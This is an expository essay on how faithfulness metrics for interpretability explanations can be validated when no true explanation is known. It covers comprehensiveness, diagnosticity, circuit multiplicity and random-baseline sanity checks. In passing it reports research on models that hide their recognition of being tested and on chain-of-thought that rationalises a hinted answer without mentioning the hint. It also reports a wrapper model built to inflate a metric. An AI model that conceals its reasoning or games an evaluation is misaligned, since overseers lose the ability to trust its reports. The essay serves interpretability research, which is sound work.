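# How to validate interpretability metrics when no true explanation is known

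## Why checking a faithfulness metric leads to a regress

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples. Developers choose this procedure but not what the network learns from it, and a large language model has billions of unlabelled weights. Interpretability research tries to work out what such networks have learned and why they produce their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from inspecting single neurons by hand to extracting meaningful units from models with billions of weights.

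Interpretability research produces explanations, which are claims about why a model gave an output or how it computes that output. It is easy to make such claims but hard to know which are true, so researchers have devised faithfulness metrics, which are scores meant to measure how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. People normally check a measuring instrument on cases where they already know the right answer, but nobody knows the true explanation for a naturally trained model.

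### Four kinds of explanation

A *feature attribution* is a list with one score per input feature (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, 2022). Each score represents that feature's importance to the output. For example, if a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, an attribution for the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." might put high scores on "like" and "great" and scores near zero on "this" and "the". Researchers often present only the top-scoring words as the explanation.

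A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that, according to the researcher, carries out a given behaviour. A well-known example comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified version of this circuit with three attention heads, which are components that move information between word positions. The first head finds the position of the name that occurs twice, and the second passes that position along. The third raises the score of every name except the repeated one, so the model outputs "Mary".

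The third kind uses the features of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). While a network processes an input it produces internal numbers, its activations, and a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated concepts. An SAE is a small extra network that learns to rewrite those activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and nothing else. Meaning comes afterwards, when a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. Their example is a question put to Claude Haiku 3.5 about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" becomes active before the model answers "Austin". (The features in that study came from a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE.)

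A *written explanation* is a statement in ordinary language, by the model itself or by someone else. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The language model Gemma-3-27B, given a script with a function randomNum(max, min), responds that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The code returns values from 2 to 11. The explanation is that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error by suggesting a range, regardless of what the code computes. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

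### Faithful and merely convincing

All four kinds can persuade people without being true. The standard distinction, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), is between *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. If the film-review model has learned that short reviews tend to be positive, an attribution that highlights "great" will be false but will convince almost everyone.

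In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, worse than one nobody believes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausibility and faithfulness from a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps its reader reach some goal.

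The distinction rules out asking people, which is the most obvious way to check a metric. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, annotators cannot write down the true explanations. They can mark the words that *ought* to decide whether a review is positive, but a model may reach the right answer for other reasons, and its mistakes need explaining just as much. A metric that rewards agreement with the annotators therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

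Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation exists, since any explanation simplifies. They call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. A metric then doesn't have to establish that an explanation is true, but it still has to give the more faithful of two explanations the better score.

### One metric, worked through

*Comprehensiveness* is among the most widely used faithfulness metrics for attributions. It is the model's confidence in its prediction on the full input, minus its confidence in the same prediction once the "important" words are gone:

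comprehensiveness = confidence(full input) − confidence(input without the important words)

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a faithfulness metric with a short film review. The model is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. The explanation picks out "like", "acting", "is" and "great". Without those words the input reads "I this movie. The", and confidence falls to 0.4. The score is the drop in confidence, 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A higher score counts as more faithful, because removing words the model relied on should lower its confidence. In practice researchers repeat the deletion with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results. A related metric, *sufficiency*, keeps only the important words and measures how much of the confidence remains.

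Strictly, the score of 0.3 shows only that the model is less confident about one string of words than about another. To draw a conclusion about the original prediction, one has to assume that the model handles "I this movie. The" in much the same way as it handles a review. There is little reason to expect that, since nobody writes such reviews and the model saw few or none in training. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) think it unlikely that a model's predictions on such remnants share the reasoning behind its predictions on whole sentences. The score is the same whether confidence dropped because the model lost words it relied on or because the remaining text is odd.

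Hsia and colleagues showed that a model's comprehensiveness scores can rise sharply while its predictions on real reviews stay the same. They trained a detector to tell whole reviews from the text left after deletion, and wrapped it around an existing model. The wrapper passed whole reviews to the original model unchanged. When the detector recognised a review with its explanation removed, the wrapper set the confidence in the original prediction to zero. On a dataset of film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness for one attribution method from 0.18 to 0.89. Highlights chosen at random rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that LIME, a well-known attribution method, scored on the model without the wrapper.

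The wrapped model is a different model, and the score correctly describes how it behaves on remnants. But the explanation was about how the model treats reviews.

Other metrics do not settle whether a faithfulness metric works, because they conflict. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, show four attributions for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's is the worst by sufficiency but the best by a metric that counts how many words one must delete before the prediction flips. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of the metrics comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Evaluators therefore have to choose a metric, and to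 choose well they need to know which one works.

### Diagnosticity, and the condition nobody can check

Chan and colleagues proposed a measure of how well a metric works, which they call *diagnosticity*. Take two explanations, u and v, of the same output. The diagnosticity of a metric F is

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

The vertical bar means "given that", so diagnosticity is how often F scores u higher among pairs where u really is more faithful. If F gets 80 of 100 pairs right, its diagnosticity is 0.8. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

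This definition is hard to fault, but the condition after the bar means that computing D(F) requires pairs in which u is known to be more faithful than v, and no one knows this for a real model. Chan and colleagues called this a paradox. They instead collect pairs in which u is more faithful with probability above 1 − ε, where ε is some small number, and prove that the result differs from the true diagnosticity by less than ε. For u they use the output of an attribution method, and for v a list of random scores.

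The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how large ε is. Chan and colleagues argue that it should be small, since attribution methods draw on the model's behaviour and random scores do not. This is sensible, but it is a judgement about how faithful attribution methods are, which the metric was supposed to measure.

Using the same kind of pairs, Zhao and Aletras measured an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for a standard form of comprehensiveness, meaning that the metric scored the attribution method above random numbers less than half the time. The metric may be poor, or the attribution methods may have been hardly more faithful than chance on those models, in which case the low figure doesn't show a flaw in the metric. Ties may also have lowered the figure, because this version of the metric cannot fall below zero and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Another version, which blanks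 out part of each word's internal representation in proportion to its importance score, reached 0.529. Zhao and Aletras take the rise as an improvement in the metric, but this assumes that the attributions really were the more faithful member of each pair.

The problem is harder for written explanations. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) points out that random text is not a possible explanation, although random numbers are a possible attribution. A false written explanation must be coherent but wrong about the model, so a researcher must already know something about what the model does to write one on purpose.

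### The regress

Set out in order, the difficulty looks like this:

1. A researcher has an explanation of a model's output and wants to know whether it is faithful. Inspection does not settle it, so the researcher scores it with a metric, F.
2. The score is evidence only if F tends to rank more faithful explanations above less faithful ones.
3. To find out whether F does so, the researcher needs pairs of explanations and must know which member of each pair is the more faithful.
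4. To know that about a trained model, the researcher needs some other means of telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones: a second metric, or a method trusted to produce true explanations. Call it G.
5. G deserves trust only if it, too, tends to get such comparisons right. That is step 2 again, with G in place of F.

This problem would remain even if comprehensiveness were a perfect metric, because nobody could show that its scores were right.

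Anyone with a neural network's files can read every weight and record every activation, but the full list is not a usable explanation. An explanation is a short summary of that list, and the difficulty is telling which summaries are accurate. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, note that only perfect knowledge of the model would supply true explanation labels. Even a dataset in which experts have marked the relevant features does not supply them, since the model may have used other features.

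Hedström and colleagues call the result the Challenge of Unverifiability. A model's predictions can be checked against the correct answers in the test data, but its explanations have no correct answers to check against. A metric takes those explanations as input, so its scores can't be checked either. Hedström and colleagues conclude that without labels nobody can establish a metric's validity, meaning whether it measures what it should. Researchers can still study its reliability, meaning whether it gives similar results under similar conditions. But a reliable metric can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high.

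Researchers who work on circuits reached the same conclusion independently. Gupta and colleagues observe that a protocol for checking circuits is valid only if it distinguishes true circuits from false ones in practice. They write that the true circuits of the models people care about are unknown, "so we cannot validate any protocol". They say earlier work avoided this problem either by relying on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which is laborious and possibly unreliable, or by building networks with known circuits. They took the second approach.

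Karvonen and colleagues also point out that interpretability tools are most valuable where nothing else can check them, because someone who can check a tool's answer by another route can often use that route and skip the tool. Their examples come from system cards, the documents that the AI company Anthropic publishes alongside its models. In the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports using such tools to investigate whether a model had recognised that it was in a test without saying so. No one knows the true answer, and Anthropic mostly hedges about how far to trust the tools.

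### Where the regress can stop

A chain of justification must rest on an unproved assumption, circle back to something it was meant to support, or go on without end. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma, and it applies to knowledge in general. It is pressing for faithfulness metrics because the chain is so short. Most measuring instruments can start from at least a few undisputed cases, which faithfulness metrics lack.

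The best candidate for an undisputed case is an intervention inside the network. In the Dallas example, researchers replaced the "Texas" feature with a "California" feature, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld regard this as the best standard available, because the test does not rely on the explanation and could have refuted it. The changed answer is a fact about the model, but it is less certain that it shows the explanation is right. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues altered what looked like the right direction in a model's activations and got the expected change in behaviour. They then activated a quite different direction in the same region and got the same change. So the successful intervention had not shown which direction the model relied on. To conclude that it had, one must assume without proof that nothing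 else would produce the same effect.

Lin and Liu complain that researchers rarely state such assumptions. They read ten interpretability papers and found no section setting out the conditions under which a paper's causal claims would follow. A larger check of thirty papers also found none, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts, so they could easily have missed one.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders show how a check can lose its independence from what it checks. One copy of a model turns an activation into a few phrases of English, and another copy reconstructs the activation from those phrases. A description scores well if the reconstruction is close to the original. Training adjusts the two copies together, so the copy used to test each description has been trained to work with the copy that produced it. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information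 to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does, and the score does not distinguish such a description from a correct one. The developers rightly backed up the findings in their case studies with other methods, so the support for those findings comes from the other methods rather than from the score.

A field can drift into an endless series of checks, though nobody recommends it. One group proposes a metric, another proposes a test for metrics, and then someone asks how we know the test works. For instance, Zaman and Srivastava compared metrics on models whose stored facts they had edited, and then had to check whether the edits had worked. Each step may be worth taking, but if every check needs another to support it, the original score is never supported.

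The proposed ways out mostly accept an assumption and differ in which one:

| Way out | Where it stops | What stands in for the missing truth |
|---|---|---|
| Fix what would count as a true explanation | Assumption | The chosen definition captures what people need to know about the model |
| Use explanations known to be false | Assumption | The false explanation really is less faithful than its partner |
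| Build networks with a known mechanism | Assumption | A metric that works on the built network also works on trained ones |
| Plant a fact or behaviour in a real language model | Assumption | The model uses what the researchers planted, in the way they intended |
| Derive the metric from axioms | Assumption | The axioms state what faithfulness requires |
| Look for agreement between metrics | Circle | Metrics with different faults would not agree by accident, an argument once made for thermometers |
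| Judge explanations by success at practical tasks | Assumption | Explanations that help do so because they are faithful |

Nobody can judge whether an explanation of a network is correct without first deciding what a correct explanation must get right. This is true even for someone who built the network by hand and knows every step it takes.

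## Deciding what would count as a true explanation

An explanation can be true of the data, true of the model, or true to the reasons people would give, and it can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that depends on a person's blood pressure but not on their age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model uses age to judge whether a reading is high. An explanation of its prediction for one patient that is true of the data would name only blood pressure, because age alone doesn't indicate who has the disease, while one that is true of the model would name both variables. A doctor would probably cite the blood pressure. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warns that a doctor who sees a high importance score on a variable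 unrelated to the disease may wrongly conclude that the model is untrustworthy.

Anyone validating a metric has to pick one of these targets, because a metric can be right about one and wrong about another.

### A model that uses an uninformative input

A model small enough to check by hand shows the difference. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, consider one with two inputs. The correct answer, z, is either 1 or −1. The first input is the answer plus random noise, and the second is the same noise by itself:

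x1 = z + noise, x2 = noise, output = x1 − x2 = z

The subtraction removes the noise, so the model is always right. If z is 1 and the noise is −3, the inputs are −2 and −3, and the output is −2 − (−3) = 1. Someone who saw only x1 would guess −1, and someone who saw only x2 would have to guess at random, because the noise is unrelated to the answer. Statisticians call an input like x2 a *suppressor*. It improves predictions without carrying any information about the answer itself, as age does in the blood pressure example.

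Now compare two ways of scoring the inputs. The first deletes an input and measures how much the model's average squared error rises. This is the idea behind pixel flipping, a faithfulness test for image models and a close relative of comprehensiveness. Without x2 the output is z + noise, so the error rises from zero to the variance of the noise. Without x1 the output is −noise, and the error is the variance plus one. The second procedure measures covariance, meaning how far each input rises and falls together with the model's output. Since the output equals z, its covariance with x2 is zero. If the noise has a variance of 4, the scores are:

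| Procedure | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Right about the data? | Right about the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |

Wilming and colleagues prove the deletion result for a more general case, where the two inputs share only part of their noise. Deletion gives x2 a score above zero whenever there is any correlation.

Haufe and colleagues judge explanations by the data. Under their rule, a method may give an input importance only if the input is statistically associated with the correct answer. LIME, integrated gradients, pixel flipping and several other popular methods break this rule. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which uses the same example, also treats giving importance to x2 as an error.

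But x2 does enter the model's computation, and without it the model would often be wrong, so an explanation that leaves it out is unfaithful. The rule suits other purposes, such as searching for causes of the disease or deciding what to treat, where a high score for age would be misleading. Haufe and colleagues argue that most uses of explanations are of this kind. They may well be right. That would be a reason not to use faithful explanations for those purposes, but a faithfulness metric could still measure faithfulness well. It is also hard to say how often the problem arises, since the effect of suppressors probably differs a great deal between applications.

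Whether the model "uses" x2 depends on which kind of change counts. If someone changes x2 and leaves x1 alone, the output changes. If the noise itself changes, both inputs shift by the same amount and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such examples call the whole notion of using a feature into question, but I think the notion is clear enough once a researcher specifies the kind of change. Deletion metrics change one input at a time, which gives the model combinations of inputs that may not have appeared in its training data, just as comprehensiveness gives it broken sentences.

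Benchmarks can conflate what is true of the data with what is true of the model. Researchers can generate a dataset in which they know exactly which features carry information about the answer. But a model trained on it may also use a suppressor, which carries no information about the answer by itself but helps cancel noise in other features, or it may ignore one of two features that carry the same information. A metric that correctly identifies the features the model uses will then get a lower score.

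### Why expert labels do not settle the matter

Human labels describe the third target, the reasons people would give. This is obvious when annotators highlight words in a review, but less so when experts judge faithfulness directly.

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer, from four models answering questions on logic, factual knowledge, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and discarded those they could not resolve. They labelled over 300 chains as unfaithful. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject.

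Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the reasoning inside the model, so the experts looked for signs in the text, such as a skipped step or an argument that seems to justify an answer already chosen. Skipped steps were the most common sign, but a model may carry out a step without writing it down, and readers can't tell from the text whether it did. The high agreement means that two experts read the text in the same way, partly because they had discussed it.

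A written explanation can also look faithful when it is not. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The model answered E to a multiple-choice problem, but when given a hint that the answer was B, it wrote a tidy derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. A reader who saw only the second response would have no reason to doubt it.

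Angdembay and colleagues also reanalysed the FaithCoT-Bench labels and found that they closely follow whether the answer was right. Of the 340 chains labelled unfaithful, 233 (69 per cent) ended in a wrong answer. The experts labelled 45 per cent of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14 per cent of those with right answers.

Angdembay and colleagues scored several metrics against the labels by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random unfaithful reasoning chain above a random faithful one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A signal that showed only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.696, and none of the automatic metrics did better. A language model prompted to judge the reasoning did better, scoring 0.782 on the full set of labelled chains. So a metric could score respectably on this benchmark by detecting wrong answers, without measuring faithfulness.

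One common metric removes steps from the chain one at a time and scores the chain as more faithful the more the probability of the answer changes. Its AUROC against the experts' labels was 0.349, which means it usually scored chains the experts called unfaithful above those they called faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which can really solve a problem recovers easily from a missing step, so the probability of its answer hardly changes. They consider this a fault in the metric. But if the model would have reached the answer without the written steps, perhaps those steps did not produce it, in which case the low score is correct. The labels don't show which interpretation is right, because the experts never saw what the model computed.

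Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal on chains they had produced with hints, which involved no annotators. They caution that this is not independent evidence, because the faithful chains in that test came from problems the model could solve unaided. They also concede that the experts could probably see which answers were wrong, so the labelling may account for some of the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness.

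The reanalysis also found that the benchmark's documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have mixed up the two groups. The labels were unaffected, and the maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026.

### Many explanations of one tiny network

There may be more than one true explanation even when a researcher has chosen the model as the target and has full access to it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list the candidates and test them.

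The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, a function of two inputs that returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An explanation has to specify which of these the network implements and which neurons carry it out.

Méloux and colleagues searched in the two ways interpretability researchers normally do. In the first, which starts from the network, they ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept those that computed XOR without error. Then they tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, accepting an interpretation if the neuron's activations separated cleanly into the gate's 0s and 1s.

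In the second, they started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. They tested the chosen neurons with interchange interventions, replacing their activations with the values from another input and making the corresponding replacement in the formula. They then checked whether the network and formula still gave the same output. Causal alignment is perfect if the outputs match on every swap.

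| What Méloux and colleagues counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR with zero error | 85 |
| Acceptable logic-gate readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Combinations of a circuit and a reading | 45,543 |
| Formulas for XOR that fit a network of this depth | 56 |
| Formulas they tested on this network | 2 |
| Placements of those two formulas with perfect causal alignment | 159 |

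Both formulas passed, each in more than one place. The search also left out candidate readings that spread one gate over several neurons.

The figure of 45,543 somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons, and many people would call the second difference minor. But the main result, which does not depend on the total, is that two different algorithms passed the strictest causal test in common use, on a network where the researchers could check every case. More data or a more careful experiment of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

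As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with formulas. No network had exactly one circuit with one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement of a formula. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

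These are toy networks, and a language model trained on many tasks may allow fewer alternative explanations. The drop in alternatives with several gates suggests this. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to larger models, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at scale.

Zero error is itself a faithfulness score, and 85 circuits achieve it. The score is wrong about 84 of them if only one is the true circuit, and wrong about none if all of them are true. Diagnosticity has the same problem, because nobody can say which of two such circuits is more faithful.

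### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Networks that behave identically can also differ inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to read a sequence one item at a time and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100 per cent accurate. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of internal units that carried the running answer. A set passed if swapping in its activations from another sequence changed the output in the right way more than 90 per cent of the time. Each network had only six units, so they could try every set. The smallest passing set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

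Versions of GPT-2 Small that differed only in the random seed used for training needed either two or three attention heads to carry the answer in the "Mary and John" task, with the pass mark at 95 per cent. In one version, the number rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training. So it isn't safe to use the true explanation of one network to check explanations of another, even if the two behave alike and were trained the same way.

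But differing sizes do not prove that the networks work differently. Two recent studies of language models reach opposite conclusions about what such differences mean.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. Some circuits came from sequences of rare words and others from sequences of common ones. The circuits looked different. In the largest model, three circuits extracted from the same kind of words shared only 21 to 27 per cent of their connections.

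Yet the differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Connections that appeared only in the rare-word circuit improved performance on common words almost as much. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by at least three of the five word conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. In those models, swapping activations between rare-word and common-word sequences also changed the answer as expected at least 94 per cent of the time. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow two different rules using different components, and their tests detected the difference. They conclude that the search algorithm picks from a set of interchangeable circuits. Their tests would miss differences at the level of word positions, or of features inside a component.

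In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. Using GPT-2 Small and the "Mary and John" task, he varied the analysis instead of the inputs. He tried 15,840 combinations of settings, with each setting taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. He then turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how many components are involved. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections.

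Mahale argues that interchangeable circuits would succeed and fail on the same prompts. His circuits agreed little more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.015), so knowing where one failed barely helped predict where another would.

The studies conflict partly because they let different things vary. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly used one search method, set to find circuits that kept most of the model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had just ten connections, and circuits of that size got only about half of the prompts right. Circuits that copy a model poorly would be expected to fail in different places. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the rate of conflicting statements fell to about 27 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits.

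Size does not explain everything, since kappa stayed close to zero even for circuits that were right 95 per cent of the time. But the circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues may also agree no more often than chance would predict. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. The circuits were right on roughly 88 to 96 per cent, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92 per cent even if their errors were unrelated. The case for a single mechanism therefore rests on the transfer and swapping results. Those are good evidence for this copying task, but they don't cover Mahale's changes in method, and Mahale studied one model and one task.

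How circuits are compared can also determine the result. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, asked whether two versions of a model trained on short logic proofs shared a circuit. The overlap was low, sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections. It was high when they compared the ten top-scoring attention heads, but no longer high once they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

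### Choosing what to hold explanations to

One response is to insist on a single true explanation and add conditions until only one candidate is left. Simplicity, the obvious condition, did not single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one extra neuron. They suggest a stricter requirement, that an explanation must account for every internal state and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. Strict conditions can narrow the candidates to one. In five retrained versions of GPT-2 Small, He and colleagues found that exactly one pair out of all 144 attention heads passed their test with a pass mark of 90 per cent, though no pair passed in the original GPT-2 Small. The danger is that the researcher's choice of pass mark determines which explanation counts as true.

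Another option is to accept a set of true explanations. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers state what quantity they claim to measure, which interventions they allow, and which explanations those interventions cannot distinguish. A good metric should then give similar scores to all the explanations in the set and lower scores to any others. Physicists accept a similar situation in classical mechanics, where two formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Having a set may be harmless if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour, but it is less satisfactory if the set contains two different algorithms and the user wanted to know which one the model runs.

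The most cautious approach is to make claims that a single experiment can test, rather than seek a complete explanation. A study by He and colleagues did this for seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that at most two attention heads are enough to carry the answer in a given task. Finding one such pair proves the claim, even if other pairs would also work. The study confirmed 220 of 223 such claims, using a procedure that limits the chance of a false confirmation to 5 per cent. Each claim took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more interventions, because every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out all pairs of heads took 100,000 to 300,000.

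Claims like these don't establish what the heads compute or whether the model has other routes to the same answer. But they are facts about real language models, so they can be used to check a metric. If a metric implies that a confirmed pair of heads cannot carry the answer under the same test, the metric is wrong, whatever the full explanation turns out to be.

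## Testing metrics on explanations known to be false

Nobody can write down the true explanation of a large model's output, but anyone can write down a false one. For a film review of twenty words, a list of twenty random numbers is an attribution. Whoever drew the numbers never consulted the model, so the list can be right only by luck. This makes for the cheapest test of a metric:

1. Take a genuine candidate, meaning an explanation that some method produced by examining the model.
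2. Make a false partner for it. One can draw random scores, shuffle the genuine ones, or run the same method on a network with random weights.
3. Score both with the metric.
4. Repeat this many times and check that the genuine candidates score clearly better.

The researcher doesn't need to know the true explanation, only that the false partner is the worse of the two.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a rule for what "clearly" should mean. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard software appeared to show a dead fish responding to human emotions.) If B is the number of random versions and k is how many of them score at least as well as the genuine one, then

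p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 20 random versions all score worse than the genuine one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just under the customary threshold of 0.05. The test is therefore practical even when each random version takes some work to make.

### Random networks and saliency maps

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used random networks to test explanation methods rather than metrics. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, usually shown as a heat map over the picture. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each stage. A map that stays the same throughout can't reflect what the network learned. In a second test, they compared the classifier's maps with those from a network that could only memorise its answers, because they had trained it on shuffled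 labels.

Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a neural network.

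Whether another method, integrated gradients, passed the check depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps. When they ignored the signs of the scores, the maps stayed similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the picture after several blocks of layers had been randomised. The similarity fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The first is that a method that returned fresh noise every time would pass easily, because two maps of pure noise have nothing in common and the method would therefore appear highly sensitive to the weights. Plain gradients are rather noisy, which may explain part of their success on these checks.

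The second problem is that a network with random upper layers still has trained lower ones. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether they are trained or random. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should remain partly alike. Binder and colleagues saw this in a standard image network when they randomised everything above its twelfth layer. In a network whose design lets signals bypass individual layers, even the outputs remained correlated after they randomised a layer.

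They also ran an occlusion test, which blurs the most important regions of an image and tracks the model's confidence. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient on this test, the reverse of the 2018 result. That doesn't settle which method is more faithful, because an occlusion test is very similar to comprehensiveness and has the same faults. The choice of task also matters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed on these images.

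### Real attributions against random ones

Chan and colleagues applied the idea to the metrics by keeping the model fixed and randomising the explanation. To make each pair for estimating diagnosticity, they picked a text at random, ran one of six versions of four attribution methods on it, and paired the result with a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. They made 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets (two of film reviews and one of news stories) and two models. The models were BERT, a widely used language model, and a CNN, a smaller and older kind of network.

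| Metric | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Confidence lost without the important words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Confidence kept with only the important words | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Whether confidence rises steadily as more important words return | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
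| Correlation | Whether removing a more important word costs more confidence | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip, fraction of words | How many words must go before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip, top word | Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which performed best and take little compute. The very poor result in the last row mostly reflects ties. Removing one word rarely changes a prediction, so the metric usually gave both explanations the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. The metric is therefore uninformative, but it did not score random numbers higher nine times out of ten.

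The figures depend on the assumption that the attribution is nearly always more faithful than the random list. If ε is the upper limit on the chance that the random list is more faithful, a measured diagnosticity can be off by almost ε. On BERT, the top three metrics are 3.4 percentage points apart, so an ε of 2 per cent is enough to leave their order uncertain. On the CNN, they are less than one point apart, so an even smaller ε would be enough. The gap between these metrics and the top-word metric is too large for any plausible error to close.

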